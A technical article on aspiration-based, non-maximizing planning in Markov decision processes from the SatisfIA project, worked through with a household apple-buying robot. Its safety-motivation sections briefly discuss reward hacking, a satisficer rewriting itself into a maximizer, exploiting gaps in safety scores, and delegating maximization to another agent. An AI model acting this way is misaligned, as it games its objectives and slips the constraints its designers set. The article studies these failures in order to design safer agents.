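# Aspiration propagation: hitting a target expected return in Markov decision processes

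## Expected-return targets and which of them can be reached

Aspiration propagation is a family of planning and learning methods that make an agent's average result equal a chosen number or fall in a chosen range, called the aspiration. Most methods for the same kind of problem maximize the average instead. At each step, the agent works out which averages it can still reach, picks an action based on the aspiration, and carries an adjusted aspiration into the next step, hence the word "propagation". Much of the research comes from SatisfIA, a project on AI agents that do not maximize, which Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The methods use Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential decisions under uncertainty.

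### Markov decision processes, returns and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the process moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, and the agent receives a scalar reward $r(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world. The state must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. For example, if the market closes at six, the state must include the time of day.

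*Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) gives a toy MDP small enough to work through by hand. A household robot starts the day at home (state $s$) and can go out for apples. Walking (action $a$) always gets it to the market (state $m$). Public transport (action $b$) gets it there with probability 2/3; otherwise the market has closed and the robot comes home with nothing. It can also stay at home all day (action $c$). At the market it buys one ($m_1$) or two ($m_2$) packs of three apples, and the day ends in a terminal state $t$. The reward is the number of apples it gains.

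One run from the start to a terminal state is an episode, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. The robot's return is 0, 3 or 6. If a process never ends, the sum could be infinite, so Sutton and Barto multiply a reward that arrives $k$ steps after the next one by $\gamma^k$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ is below 1. The robot's day ends after at most two decisions, so its return needs no discounting. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer assume throughout that the MDP has finitely many states and no cycles, so the agent can never return to a state it has left. Including the time step in the state guarantees that no state repeats.

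A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. A policy may also have memory, as when the robot tosses a coin in the morning and lets the result govern the whole day. The expected return of a policy is the average return over many episodes. Two functions keep track of it. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return still to come when the agent is in $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return still to come when the agent takes $a$ in $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. For a policy without memory, the Bellman equations tie them together:

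$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a),\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl(r(s,a,s')+V^{\pi}(s')\bigr).$$

The value of a state is the average of its action values. The value of an action is the average of the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, taken over the states the action may lead to. Terminal states have value 0, so we can compute the other values by working backwards from them.

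Suppose the robot picks its actions uniformly at random in every state. At the market it averages $(3+6)/2=4.5$ apples. Walking is therefore worth 4.5, public transport $\tfrac23\cdot 4.5=3$, and staying home 0. The value of the starting state is $(4.5+3+0)/3=2.5$.

The usual problem is to find the policy with the highest value. The equation for that value has a maximum where the one above has an average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the value of a state as the maximum, over all actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. The robot's best policy is to walk and buy two packs, which gives 6 apples every time. Sutton and Barto base reinforcement learning on the premise, which they call the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be thought of as maximizing an expected sum of rewards.

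### Hitting a number

Here the agent is instead given a number $e$ and has to act so that its expected return equals $e$. With $e=2.5$, walking and buying two packs every day fails, and so does staying at home, but uniformly random behaviour happens to succeed.

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer call a single reward a Delta and the return a Total, because in their setting more of the accumulated quantity isn't necessarily better. It could be the global mean temperature, a client's body mass or the position of the agent's right thumb. In one example, a household eats 21 apples a week on average and likes to keep about five in reserve, so with $x$ apples in stock it sends a robot shopping with an expected-return target of $21+(5-x)$. Over many weeks the overshoots and undershoots roughly cancel, and the stock hovers around 26 just after a trip and around 5 just before the next. A target for the average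 makes sense for a repeated task like this, but it fits a one-time task less well because nobody will observe the average.

A target probability can also be written as an expected-return target. If the reward is 1 for ending in an acceptable terminal state and 0 everywhere else, the expected return is the probability of ending in an acceptable state. An agent that must make this probability equal 0.95 therefore has an expected-return target of 0.95.

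Satisficing is similar, but a satisficer only needs an expected return of *at least* $e$. A maximizer meets that condition whenever any agent can. With a threshold of 2.5 apples, the robot that always brings home six is therefore a satisficer.

Armstrong (2011) went further in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, arguing that a satisficer that can rewrite itself has an easy way to reach its threshold: become a maximizer of the same quantity, which by definition does at least as well in expectation. A reader of the post gave the example of an agent with a threshold of 9 expected paperclips that goes on a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, then 10 if it refuses the 9. A satisficer that judges offers one at a time accepts the 9, so its expectation before the toss is $(8+9)/2=8.5$, which is below the threshold. A maximizer would refuse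 the 9 and have an expectation of $(8+10)/2=9$, so the satisficer should rewrite itself as a maximizer before the show begins.

One reader objected that a satisficer whose expectation already clears the threshold has no reason to change anything. Another proposed a two-sided goal, with utility 1 while the expected number of paperclips lies between 8 and 11 and utility 0 otherwise. Such an agent would lose by becoming a maximizer, which would push the number past 11. Armstrong answered that this is just a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and that the remaining disagreement was about words. He may be right about the words, but a two-sided goal does change which behaviour meets the goal. A target of exactly $e$ is the narrowest two-sided goal, and an agent that maximizes the average misses it unless $e$ is the highest achievable average.

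Penalizing the robot by the squared distance between its return and 2.5 turns the equality target into an ordinary reward, but the robot then misses the target. The penalties for its possible returns of 0, 3 and 6 are 6.25, 0.25 and 12.25, so it walks to the market and buys one pack every day, and its expected return is 3. For any reward function on a finite MDP, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. The robot has six deterministic policies, with expected returns of 0 (twice, since the choice at the market doesn't matter if it stays at home), 2, 3, 4 and 6, so none of them hits 2.5. A reward function could at most make several policies equally good, and something other than the reward would then have to determine the mixture that hits the target.

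### Why SatisfIA wanted such agents

The SatisfIA project is motivated by concern about artificial general intelligence. Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Informal introduction*, suppose that its development may be inevitable, and that it may be impossible to write down an objective function that a very capable agent could safely maximize. People have not agreed on universal values and may never do so. Even an adequate objective might be hard to formalize, or too complicated for anyone to verify that the agent follows it. Maximization makes small errors in the objective more harmful because the policy with the highest score often exploits them, a pattern known as specification gaming or reward hacking. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, add that such policies often involve extreme or nonsensical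 actions. SatisfIA therefore adopted the working hypothesis that an agent must never maximize a function of the state or trajectory of the world. The agent's goals are constraints, the simplest of which is an expected-return target. This goes further than quantilization, a related proposal in which the agent draws at random from its top few percent of actions, because a quantilizer still ranks actions by a utility function.

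The second attraction is that a maximization goal usually leaves one policy or a few equivalent ones, whereas a constraint leaves many, and the designer can choose among them by other criteria, such as how much the agent disturbs its surroundings. But a target for the average return doesn't specify how the agent reaches it, so any safety has to come from the rule for choosing among the policies. Jacobs and colleagues describe the project as exploratory and ask readers to grant their hypotheses for the sake of argument, so they assume the danger of maximizing rather than demonstrate it. Heitzig and a collaborator began with learning agents but ran into problems that had more to do with the learning algorithms than with aspirations. They switched to planning with a known model of the environment, where the achievable targets can be determined exactly.

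### Feasibility intervals

The planning agent has a world model, meaning the transition probabilities and rewards it calculates with. For now, suppose that the model is correct. The feasibility interval of a state is the range of expected returns that some policy can produce from there on; the feasibility interval of an action is the same range once the agent has committed to that action. Write them as

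$$V(s)=[V_{\min}(s),\,V_{\max}(s)],\qquad Q(s,a)=[Q_{\min}(s,a),\,Q_{\max}(s,a)].$$

The upper ends are the values of the policy that maximizes expected return, the lower ends those of the policy that minimizes it. The agent calculates both and need not follow either. Each takes one sweep through the model. The maximizing sweep uses

$$Q_{\max}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl(r(s,a,s')+V_{\max}(s')\bigr),\qquad V_{\max}(s)=\max_a Q_{\max}(s,a),$$

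and the minimizing sweep uses

$$Q_{\min}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl(r(s,a,s')+V_{\min}(s')\bigr),\qquad V_{\min}(s)=\min_a Q_{\min}(s,a),$$

with both values equal to 0 at terminal states. Since the model has no cycles, one can order the states so that every state comes after all of its possible successors, and then each equation refers only to numbers already in hand. This is backward induction.

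For the robot, backward induction begins at the market. One pack is worth 3 and two packs are worth 6, both for certain, so the market's interval is $[3,6]$. Walking always leads to the market and yields no apples on the way, so its interval is also $[3,6]$. Public transport reaches the market with probability $\tfrac23$ and otherwise yields nothing, so its interval runs from $\tfrac23\cdot3+\tfrac13\cdot0=2$ to $\tfrac23\cdot6+\tfrac13\cdot0=4$. Staying home always yields 0. The starting state's interval runs from the lowest of the actions' lower ends to the highest of their upper ends.

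| Where the robot stands | Minimizing sweep | Maximizing sweep | Feasibility interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the market ($m$) | 3 | 6 | [3, 6] |
| At home, about to walk ($a$) | 3 | 6 | [3, 6] |
| At home, about to take transport ($b$) | 2 | 4 | [2, 4] |
| At home, about to stay in ($c$) | 0 | 0 | [0, 0] |
| At home, undecided ($s$) | 0 | 6 | [0, 6] |

These are ranges of averages, and actual outcomes can lie outside them. For example, a robot on public transport may come home with 0 or 6 apples, both outside $[2,4]$.

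The three action intervals do not cover the state's interval, $[0,6]$. No action has a feasible average of 1 apple, since staying home gives 0 and the other two give at least 2. The robot can still average 1 by randomizing before it sets out, for example by taking transport half the time, intending to buy one pack, and staying home the other half. Dima and colleagues include this randomization in the recursion by defining a state's feasibility set as everything one can get by choosing probabilities for the actions and averaging over the actions' own sets. With a single kind of reward, this set is the smallest interval that contains all the action intervals.

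The calculation takes little compute for a planning problem. Each sweep visits every combination of state, action and possible successor once, so the running time is linear in the number of such combinations, and the agent does the calculation only once, before the episode starts. Listing all policies and sorting them by value would be infeasible in any sizeable model, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With discounting, the same equations carry a factor $\gamma$ in front of the successor's value. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer think that cycles and infinite horizons are manageable as well, with some care over whether the averages exist. An agent without a model has to estimate both ends of each interval from experience.

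### Every target in the interval, and no other

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer call the following lemma the trivial guarantee. If the world model predicts transitions correctly, then some decision algorithm makes the expected return equal to $e$ if and only if $e$ lies in the feasibility interval $[V_{\min}(s_0),V_{\max}(s_0)]$ of the starting state $s_0$.

One direction holds because no policy has an expected return above $V_{\max}(s_0)$. This is true by definition for memoryless policies, and backward induction proves it for policies with memory too. In a terminal state every policy collects 0, which equals $V_{\max}$ there. Now take a state $s$ and suppose the bound holds in all its possible successors. After action $a$, whatever the agent remembers and does next, its expected return is a weighted average of terms no larger than $r(s,a,s')+V_{\max}(s')$, so it is at most $Q_{\max}(s,a)$, which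 is at most $V_{\max}(s)$. Randomizing over actions averages values that all satisfy the bound, so the result satisfies it too. Working backward through the model to $s_0$ gives the bound for the whole episode. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that no policy has an expected return below $V_{\min}(s_0)$.

For the other direction, take a target $e$ inside the interval and compute its relative position, which is 0 at the lower end and 1 at the upper end:

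$$\lambda=\frac{e-V_{\min}(s_0)}{V_{\max}(s_0)-V_{\min}(s_0)}.$$

The agent follows the maximizing policy for the whole episode with probability $\lambda$, and the minimizing policy with probability $1-\lambda$. Its expected return is $\lambda V_{\max}(s_0)+(1-\lambda)V_{\min}(s_0)$, which equals $e$ by the choice of $\lambda$. If $V_{\max}(s_0)=V_{\min}(s_0)$, every policy has the same expected return and any $\lambda\in[0,1]$ works.

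So the robot can average any number of apples from 0 to 6, but no other number. If the household had applied its standing rule to this small market, with a target of $26-x$ for $x$ apples in stock, the robot could have met the target only when $x$ was between 20 and 26. With five apples in stock, the target would be 21, which no algorithm can reach on average because the market sells only six.

The agent that tosses the coin has to remember how it fell, but Dima and colleagues show that memory doesn't make any additional expected returns reachable. For every policy with memory, there is a memoryless one that takes each action in each state as often on average, and the two have the same expected return because it depends only on these frequencies. Dima and colleagues conclude that the feasible values are exactly the mixtures of the values of deterministic memoryless policies. For the robot,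 these are the mixtures of 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6, which again form the interval $[0,6]$.

The lemma also makes it possible to measure the slack that SatisfIA hoped for. A memoryless policy for the robot comes down to three free numbers: the probability $p_a$ of walking, the probability $p_b$ of taking transport, and the probability $p_2$ of buying two packs on reaching the market. Its expected return is

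$$\left(p_a+\tfrac23\,p_b\right)\left(3+3p_2\right).$$

Setting this expression equal to 2.5 removes one degree of freedom and leaves two. Uniformly random choice is one solution. Another is to walk with probability 5/6, stay home otherwise, and always buy a single pack. A third is to take transport every day and buy two packs with probability 1/4. Setting the expression equal to 6 leaves no freedom, because the robot has to walk and buy two packs every time. A target at the top of the interval is therefore equivalent to maximizing expected return, and a target close to the top leaves the agent almost as little choice.

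### Two crude methods

The proof of the lemma gives a working algorithm, which is to toss a biased coin once at the start. For a target of 2.5 apples, $\lambda=2.5/6=5/12$. With probability 5/12 the robot walks to the market and buys everything it can, and otherwise it stays home, so its expected return is exactly 2.5 apples.

Tossing a coin between maximizing and minimizing is useless for building a non-maximizing agent, because once the coin has landed, the agent is a pure maximizer or a pure minimizer for the rest of the episode. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer illustrate this with an agent whose task is to return the climate to its pre-industrial state by hitting a target global mean temperature. The agent would cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the expected temperature equals the target. An equality target rules out an agent that always maximizes,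 but it still allows one that maximizes some of the time. Jacobs and colleagues mention a related problem, that an agent might hand the maximizing over to another agent, but they leave it outside the scope of their project.

The other crude method tosses the coin at every step. In each state the agent takes the action with the largest $Q_{\max}$ with a fixed probability $p$, and the action with the smallest $Q_{\min}$ with probability $1-p$. The expected return varies continuously from its minimum at $p=0$ to its maximum at $p=1$, so by the intermediate value theorem some $p$ produces the target exactly. Finding that $p$ requires solving an equation. The robot walks with probability $p$ and, once at the market, buys two packs with probability $p$, so the equation is the quadratic $p(3+3p)=2.5$, which gives $p\approx0.54$. In a longer episode the equation becomes a polynomial whose degree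 can be as high as the number of decisions.

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer consider it unclear how to find the right $p$ in practice, which seems too pessimistic when the model is known and small enough to sweep repeatedly. One backward pass gives the expected return for any given $p$, so one can close in on a solution by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. This search takes one pass per halving, must be repeated for every new target, and reaches the target only to within some tolerance, whereas the single coin toss hits it exactly and takes one division. Their objection still holds for models too large for repeated sweeps.

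The more serious defect is that each individual action is still the one a maximizer or a minimizer would take. Over a long episode the pushes up and down may balance out, so that the final return is less extreme than under the single coin toss, but the agent keeps switching between the two kinds of behaviour. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer suspect, on intuition, that it would be less predictable than an agent that tosses once and sticks to the result.

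Both methods also never take public transport, the robot's most natural option, because it neither maximizes nor minimizes the expected number of apples. With a target of 2.5, it is the only action whose own feasibility interval, $[2,4]$, contains the target, so the robot could choose it without randomizing at home and could still reach the target in expectation.

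## Mixing two actions around the target

Algorithm 1, the basic algorithm of the SatisfIA sequence, also uses a biased coin to choose between actions, but these can be moderate actions, so the robot can take public transport. At each step, the agent converts the state-aspiration, its target for the return still to come, into a target for every available action. It then picks two actions and tosses a coin to decide which one to take. After observing the next state, it works out the target to pursue from there.

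### A target for each action

An action-aspiration is the expected return that the agent will aim for if it takes a particular action. Write $E(s)$ for the state-aspiration and $E(s,a)$ for the action-aspiration of action $a$. If the action's feasibility interval contains the target, the action-aspiration equals the target. Otherwise it is the nearest end of the interval:

$$E(s,a)=\min\bigl\{\max\{E(s),\,Q_{\min}(s,a)\},\;Q_{\max}(s,a)\bigr\}.$$

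This operation is called clipping. For the apple-buying robot at home, it gives the following action-aspirations for targets of 2.5 and 3.5 apples.

| Action | Feasibility interval | Target 2.5 | Target 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk ($a$) | [3, 6] | 3 | 3.5 |
| Public transport ($b$) | [2, 4] | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Stay home ($c$) | [0, 0] | 0 | 0 |

The 3 in the first row is the lowest average number of apples that walking allows, so a robot that walks with this action-aspiration has to buy a single pack at the market, as a minimizer would. In general, if an action's interval lies entirely above the target, its action-aspiration is the lower end of the interval and the agent minimizes expected return from then on, while an interval entirely below the target gives the upper end and the agent maximizes.

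Clipping needs only the two ends of each action's interval, so the work per step grows in proportion to the number of actions. For this reason, Heitzig, Dima and Fischer want any rule for setting action-aspirations to treat each action separately. With 1,000 actions, a rule that compared all pairs would consider about half a million pairs at every step.

### The mixing probability

The agent next picks a lower action $a^-$, whose action-aspiration is at most the target, and an upper action $a^+$, whose action-aspiration is at least the target. These are the bracketing actions. It takes $a^+$ with probability $p$ and $a^-$ with probability $1-p$, so the average of the two action-aspirations is $(1-p)\,E(s,a^-)+p\,E(s,a^+)$. Setting this average equal to $E(s)$ and solving for $p$ gives

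$$p=\frac{E(s)-E(s,a^-)}{E(s,a^+)-E(s,a^-)}.$$

Since the target lies between the two action-aspirations, $p$ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the target is 2.5 apples and the robot picks staying home as the lower action and walking to the market as the upper one. Their action-aspirations are 0 and 3, so the robot walks with probability $p=2.5/3=5/6$. When it walks, it buys one pack of three apples, so it averages $\tfrac56\cdot3=2.5$ apples and never brings home more than three. With the single coin toss at the start of the day, it brought home either six apples or none.

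If the robot picks public transport as the upper action instead, the formula gives $p=(2.5-0)/(2.5-0)=1$, so it takes public transport for certain. It does the same if public transport is the lower action and walking the upper one, because then $p=(2.5-2.5)/(3-2.5)=0$. Whenever the target lies in the interval of exactly one of the two actions, the agent takes that action without randomizing, since any chance of taking the other would move the average off target.

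With a target of 3.5, both walking and public transport have intervals that contain the target. If the robot picks these two, the formula gives 0/0. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer then set the probability to 1/2, but any other probability would work, because either action can achieve an average of 3.5. If the robot walks, it arrives at the market with a target of 3.5 and has to mix again, this time between buying one pack and two. Their action-aspirations are 3 and 6, so it buys two packs with probability $0.5/3=1/6$.

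The robot never stays home when the target is 3.5, because both possible upper actions have an action-aspiration of 3.5, so $p$ is 1 whenever the robot pairs one of them with staying home. It could also hit 3.5 by walking and buying two packs with probability 7/12 and staying home otherwise. Clipping therefore rules out some policies that meet the target. It also rules out the uniformly random policy, which averages 2.5 apples, because under clipping a robot that walks with a target of 2.5 always buys one pack.

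### Why there is always a pair

The mixing formula requires an action on each side of the target. The agent can always find such actions if the target lies in the state's feasibility interval.

The lower end of the state's interval, $V_{\min}(s)$, is the smallest of the actions' lower ends, so at least one action has an interval that starts there. Since $V_{\min}(s)$ is at most the target, clipping the target to this action's interval either leaves it unchanged or lowers it to the interval's upper end. The action therefore qualifies as a lower action. Similarly, an action whose interval ends at $V_{\max}(s)$ qualifies as an upper action, because clipping to its interval cannot lower the target.

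For the robot at home, staying in can be the lower action and walking can be the upper action for every target from 0 to 6. Public transport can be the lower action for targets of at least 2 and the upper action for targets of at most 4, so it can be either for targets between 2 and 4. If the household asks for 7 apples, there is no upper action because all three action-aspirations are below 7.

The argument also works with milder reference policies than the maximizing and minimizing ones. Dima and colleagues allow any memoryless policies as references and restrict the agent to targets between their values. A policy's value in a state is an average of its action values there, so at least one action value is at or below that average and at least one is at or above it. Some action's interval therefore starts at or below the target, and some action's interval ends at or above it. When the target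 falls outside an action's interval, clipping to these narrower intervals makes the agent follow one of the milder policies instead of the maximizing or minimizing one, so it behaves less extremely.

### Why the target is clipped here and not rescaled

Instead of clipping the target to make it feasible for each action, the agent could compute the target's relative position in the state's interval and give each action the value at the same relative position in its own interval. The mixing formula still works with these action-aspirations and gives the same expected return, but the spread of outcomes differs.

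The argument for clipping relies on a small example, which also appears in *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, SatisfIA's summary of its sequence for the Effective Altruism Forum. An agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days, and its target is one apple in total. On the first day the state's interval is $[0,2]$. Buying nothing has the interval $[0,1]$, and buying an apple has $[1,2]$.

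If the agent rescales, the target is halfway along the state's interval, so the action-aspirations are 0.5 for not buying and 1.5 for buying, and the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them. Either way, it still needs half an apple on average from the second day, so it tosses another fair coin. It ends up with 0, 1 or 2 apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

If the agent clips the target to each action's interval, both action-aspirations are 1, because both intervals contain the target. If it buys an apple on the first day, it needs none on the second. Otherwise it still needs one and buys it on the second day, so it ends up with exactly one apple either way.

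With rescaling, the spread in the total grows with the length of the task. If the target is 50 apples over 100 days, a rescaling agent tosses a fair coin each day to decide whether to buy an apple, and its total has a standard deviation of 5 apples, while a clipping agent buys 50 apples every time.

The robot with a target of 2.5 apples shows the same effect. The target is 5/12 of the way along $[0,6]$, so rescaling gives 4.25 for walking, about 2.83 for public transport and 0 for staying home. None of these equals 2.5, so the robot can no longer take public transport every time and has to stay home on some days, whichever upper action it picks. If it pairs staying home with walking, it walks with probability 10/17 and buys two packs on 5/12 of those trips. It brings home nothing on 41 percent of days, three apples on 34 percent and six on 25 percent. With clipping and the same pair, it brings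 home nothing on 17 percent of days and three apples on the rest.

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer acknowledge that rescaling has one advantage. It puts a target from the interior of the state's interval in the interior of each action's interval, so it doesn't turn the agent into a maximizer or minimizer for the rest of the episode, as clipping sometimes does. But they think rescaling goes too far, because it makes the return far more variable even in very simple environments. Clipping looks like the right choice when many actions can still reach the target, since it then doesn't push the agent to an extreme. When few can, as at the end of a long task, the agent will often clip to an endpoint, and the argument for clipping is weaker.

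### Which two actions to pick

The formula for $p$ works for any pair of actions that brackets the target, so the designer can steer the agent's behaviour by choosing the pair.

An obvious rule is to pick the actions whose action-aspirations are nearest to the target on each side. The SatisfIA summary measures nearness by the squared deviation

$$\mathrm{SDA}(s,a)=\frac{\bigl(E(s,a)-E(s)\bigr)^2}{\bigl(V_{\max}(s)-V_{\min}(s)\bigr)^2},$$

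which is 0 for every action whose interval contains the target. With a target of 2.5, it is 0 for public transport, about 0.007 for walking and about 0.17 for staying home, so a robot that minimizes it always takes public transport. This removes the coin toss from the step whenever at least one action's interval contains the target.

*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* gives two reasons against strict minimization. There may be only one or two minimizing actions, particularly near the end of an episode, which leaves the agent no room to prefer a safer one. Many members of the team also have the intuition that randomization makes an agent safer, which they note is also the intuition behind quantilization. They recommend drawing the lower and the upper action independently, each with probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta\cdot\mathrm{SDA}(s,a))$ among the actions that qualify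 on that side. The draw is nearly uniform for small $\beta$ and approaches minimization as $\beta$ grows. With $\beta=10$ the robot takes public transport about 93 percent of the time.

A commenter on the post that introduced Algorithm 1 gave a different reason to distrust close fits. The commenter summed up the method as mixing policies from above and below the target, and added that these should come from some "mostly safe" distribution instead of being the ones closest to the target. This is because the closest ones might involve an inner optimization for exactly that number, whereas people want the agent to "do something reasonable that gets close to the target". Heitzig replied that this was exactly right.

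The worry applies when the agent chooses among a very large number of complicated actions, not when a robot has three actions that involve no optimization. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer mention that an action may be to give another agent a subtask. Among thousands of possible subtasks, the one that promises exactly 2.5 apples may well have the other agent go to great lengths to make the average exactly 2.5. A sloppier subtask that promises around 2 or 3 would serve the household equally well once the coin has corrected the average. The reader and Heitzig offered no example of this happening, so it remains only a plausible argument. It does show that mixing is useful for more than hitting the target, because the agent doesn't need any single action that fits the target precisely.

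Instead of picking the closest actions, the robot can draw them at random. Even a uniform draw strongly favours actions whose intervals contain the target. For a target of 2.5, the lower action is staying home or public transport, the upper one is public transport or walking, and all four combinations are equally likely. Public transport appears in three of them, and the robot takes it each time. In the fourth, it walks with probability 5/6 and otherwise stays home. Overall, it takes public transport with probability 3/4, walks with probability 5/24 and stays home with probability 1/24.

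Replying to another reader about quantilizers and satisficers that choose uniformly among all good enough policies, Heitzig wrote that unsafe ways of meeting a goal might not be rare enough for a random choice to avoid them. Drawing from a trusted distribution instead partly addresses this. Such a distribution might record how often people in the same position take each action, so that an action nobody takes has almost no chance of being drawn.

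How well the trusted distribution protects against odd actions depends on the target. Let $w(a)$ be the trusted probability of an action, and let $m_-$ and $m_+$ be the total trusted probability of the actions that qualify as lower and as upper. The agent can take $a$ only if it draws it on at least one side, so it takes $a$ with probability at most

$$w(a)\left(\frac1{m_-}+\frac1{m_+}\right).$$

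The bound keeps a rare action rare when the upper and lower totals are both large, but it is useless when either is tiny. Suppose people walk 60 percent of the time, take public transport 10 percent and stay home 30 percent, and that once in a thousand cases somebody strips a neighbour's orchard of 20 apples. With a target of 2.5, the robot almost never raids the orchard, because walking and public transport make up nearly all of the upper side. With a target of 7, the orchard is the only upper action, so the robot has to include it in every mix and raids the orchard on about 17 percent of days. A trusted distribution therefore helps little when the target lies beyond what trusted actions can achieve.

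Dima and colleagues propose a version that interferes less with the designer's preferred way of choosing actions. It handles several quantities at once. For a single quantity, the agent draws three candidates, the first from all actions and the other two from the actions on either side of the target. It gives the first candidate as much probability as the target allows and uses the other two only to correct the average. The agent can draw each candidate by any procedure, including a random one.

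### Scoring actions for moderation

Heitzig prefers explicit safety criteria to plain randomization, and the SatisfIA summary tests two simple ones on another apple problem. An agent has a week to come home with fourteen apples, and each day it can harvest or eat up to six. At the start, every action's interval contains 14, so all actions are equally close to the target and the choice depends on the safety criterion.

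The first criterion penalizes an action-aspiration that lies far from the middle of the action's interval, in the hope that this makes the agent behave moderately. On the first day, harvesting $x$ apples has the interval $[x-36,\,x+36]$, whose middle is $x$, so the agent gets closest to 14 by harvesting six, the most it can. It harvests six again on the second day, two on the third and none after that. The second criterion penalizes large changes to the stock on the current day. An agent that minimizes it does nothing for four days, harvests two apples on the fifth and then has to harvest six on each of the last two.

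Both criteria were meant to prevent extreme actions, but each produces two days of them, at opposite ends of the week. Adding the two penalties helps only partly, since the agent still harvests six apples on the first day, then four, two and one. The summary attributes these problems to scores that cover only one step ahead. SatisfIA's proposed replacements cover more steps, for example by estimating how far the final state will be from the initial one, and the agent can compute them recursively, much like the feasibility intervals.

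Better scores would not settle how strongly the agent should minimize them. A designer who combined every plausible safety criterion into one score might still have missed one, and an agent that strictly minimized the score would then exploit the gap, which is the failure SatisfIA set out to avoid. The summary therefore recommends drawing the action at random in a way that favours low scores, with $\beta$ set so that the odds between the most and least likely actions stay fixed.

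## Passing the target on to the next state

An action-aspiration covers the reward from the action itself and from everything that follows. Once the robot has acted, it needs a target only for what follows, and it knows which state the action led to. If it took public transport, for instance, it now knows whether it reached the market in time. The second half of each step turns the action-aspiration into a state-aspiration for this new state.

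### Consistency and feasibility

Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, a report on an internship that Heitzig supervised, gives two conditions for any rule that passes a target on. Consistency means that the reward plus the discounted next target must average out to the current target. For a single action this is

$$E(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl(r(s,a,s')+\gamma E(s')\bigr).$$

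Dumas also averages over the agent's choice of action. The coin toss between the bracketing actions already takes care of that part, so it is enough if the equation holds for each action separately. Feasibility means that some policy can reach the next target from the next state:

$$V_{\min}(s')\le E(s')\le V_{\max}(s')\quad\text{for every state } s' \text{ that the action can lead to.}$$

An agent that violates feasibility reaches a state where no pair of actions brackets its target, so it misses that target whatever it does. An agent that violates consistency can meet every target it sets itself and still miss the one people gave it. If both conditions hold at every step, one can prove by backward induction over the episode that the expected return equals the original target.

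*Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a post about the same internship, gives an example of feasibility without consistency. The agent doesn't pass on a target, but aims for the same relative position $\lambda$ between its lowest and highest action value in every state. In the first state it can stop with nothing or go on to a second state, where it can collect 0 or 20. It goes on with probability $\lambda$ and then collects $20\lambda$ on average, so its expected return is $20\lambda^2$. Setting $\lambda=\tfrac12$ therefore produces 5, although the midpoint of the feasibility interval $[0,20]$ is 10. Every target the agent faces is feasible, but its targets in the two states don't add up to any number chosen in advance.

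Targets that meet both conditions exist exactly when the action-aspiration lies in the action's feasibility interval. The right-hand side of the consistency equation equals $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ if every possible next state gets its lowest feasible target, and $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ if every one gets its highest. Raising the targets gradually from lowest to highest produces every value in between. Clipping puts the action-aspiration into this interval, so it guarantees that such targets exist.

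### The hard update

The obvious rule is to subtract what the agent has just received. Dumas calls this a hard update:

$$E(s')=\frac{E(s)-r}{\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, a robot that wants 6 apples and has just picked up 3 now wants 3. The division by $\gamma$ is there because the new target counts rewards from the next state's point of view, where they weigh more. Applying the rule $t$ times gives

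$$E(s_t)=\frac{1}{\gamma^{t}}\Bigl(E(s_0)-\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{k}r_k\Bigr),$$

where $r_k$ is the reward from step $k$, counting from 0. The state-aspiration is therefore a running balance of what the agent still has to collect. With discounting the balance grows while it stands open. An agent with $\gamma=0.9$ that is 5 short of its target and receives nothing for ten steps then needs $5/0.9^{10}\approx14.3$.

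The hard update is always consistent. Multiplying the formula by $\gamma$ and adding $r$ gives $r+\gamma E(s')=E(s)$ for each outcome, so the average over outcomes also equals $E(s)$. The formula doesn't involve probabilities or feasibility intervals, so the agent can apply it without a world model.

The same subtraction appears in a well-known family of learning methods that includes *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021). Decision Transformer trains a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on recorded episodes. At each step the network receives the recent states and actions and the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. It learns to predict the recorded action. To use the trained network, the user sets the first return-to-go to the desired return and then subtracts each reward as it arrives, which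 is the hard update with $\gamma=1$.

During training, a return-to-go is always a number that some episode really produced from that point on. At test time, nothing ensures that the balance is attainable. Users often start with an unattainable number on purpose. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), the initial value is generally higher than the maximum theoretical return, to push the network towards high rewards. Each reward then lowers the balance by exactly its own size and the best return still possible by at least as much, so the balance stays out of reach for the whole episode and works as an instruction to do as well as possible.

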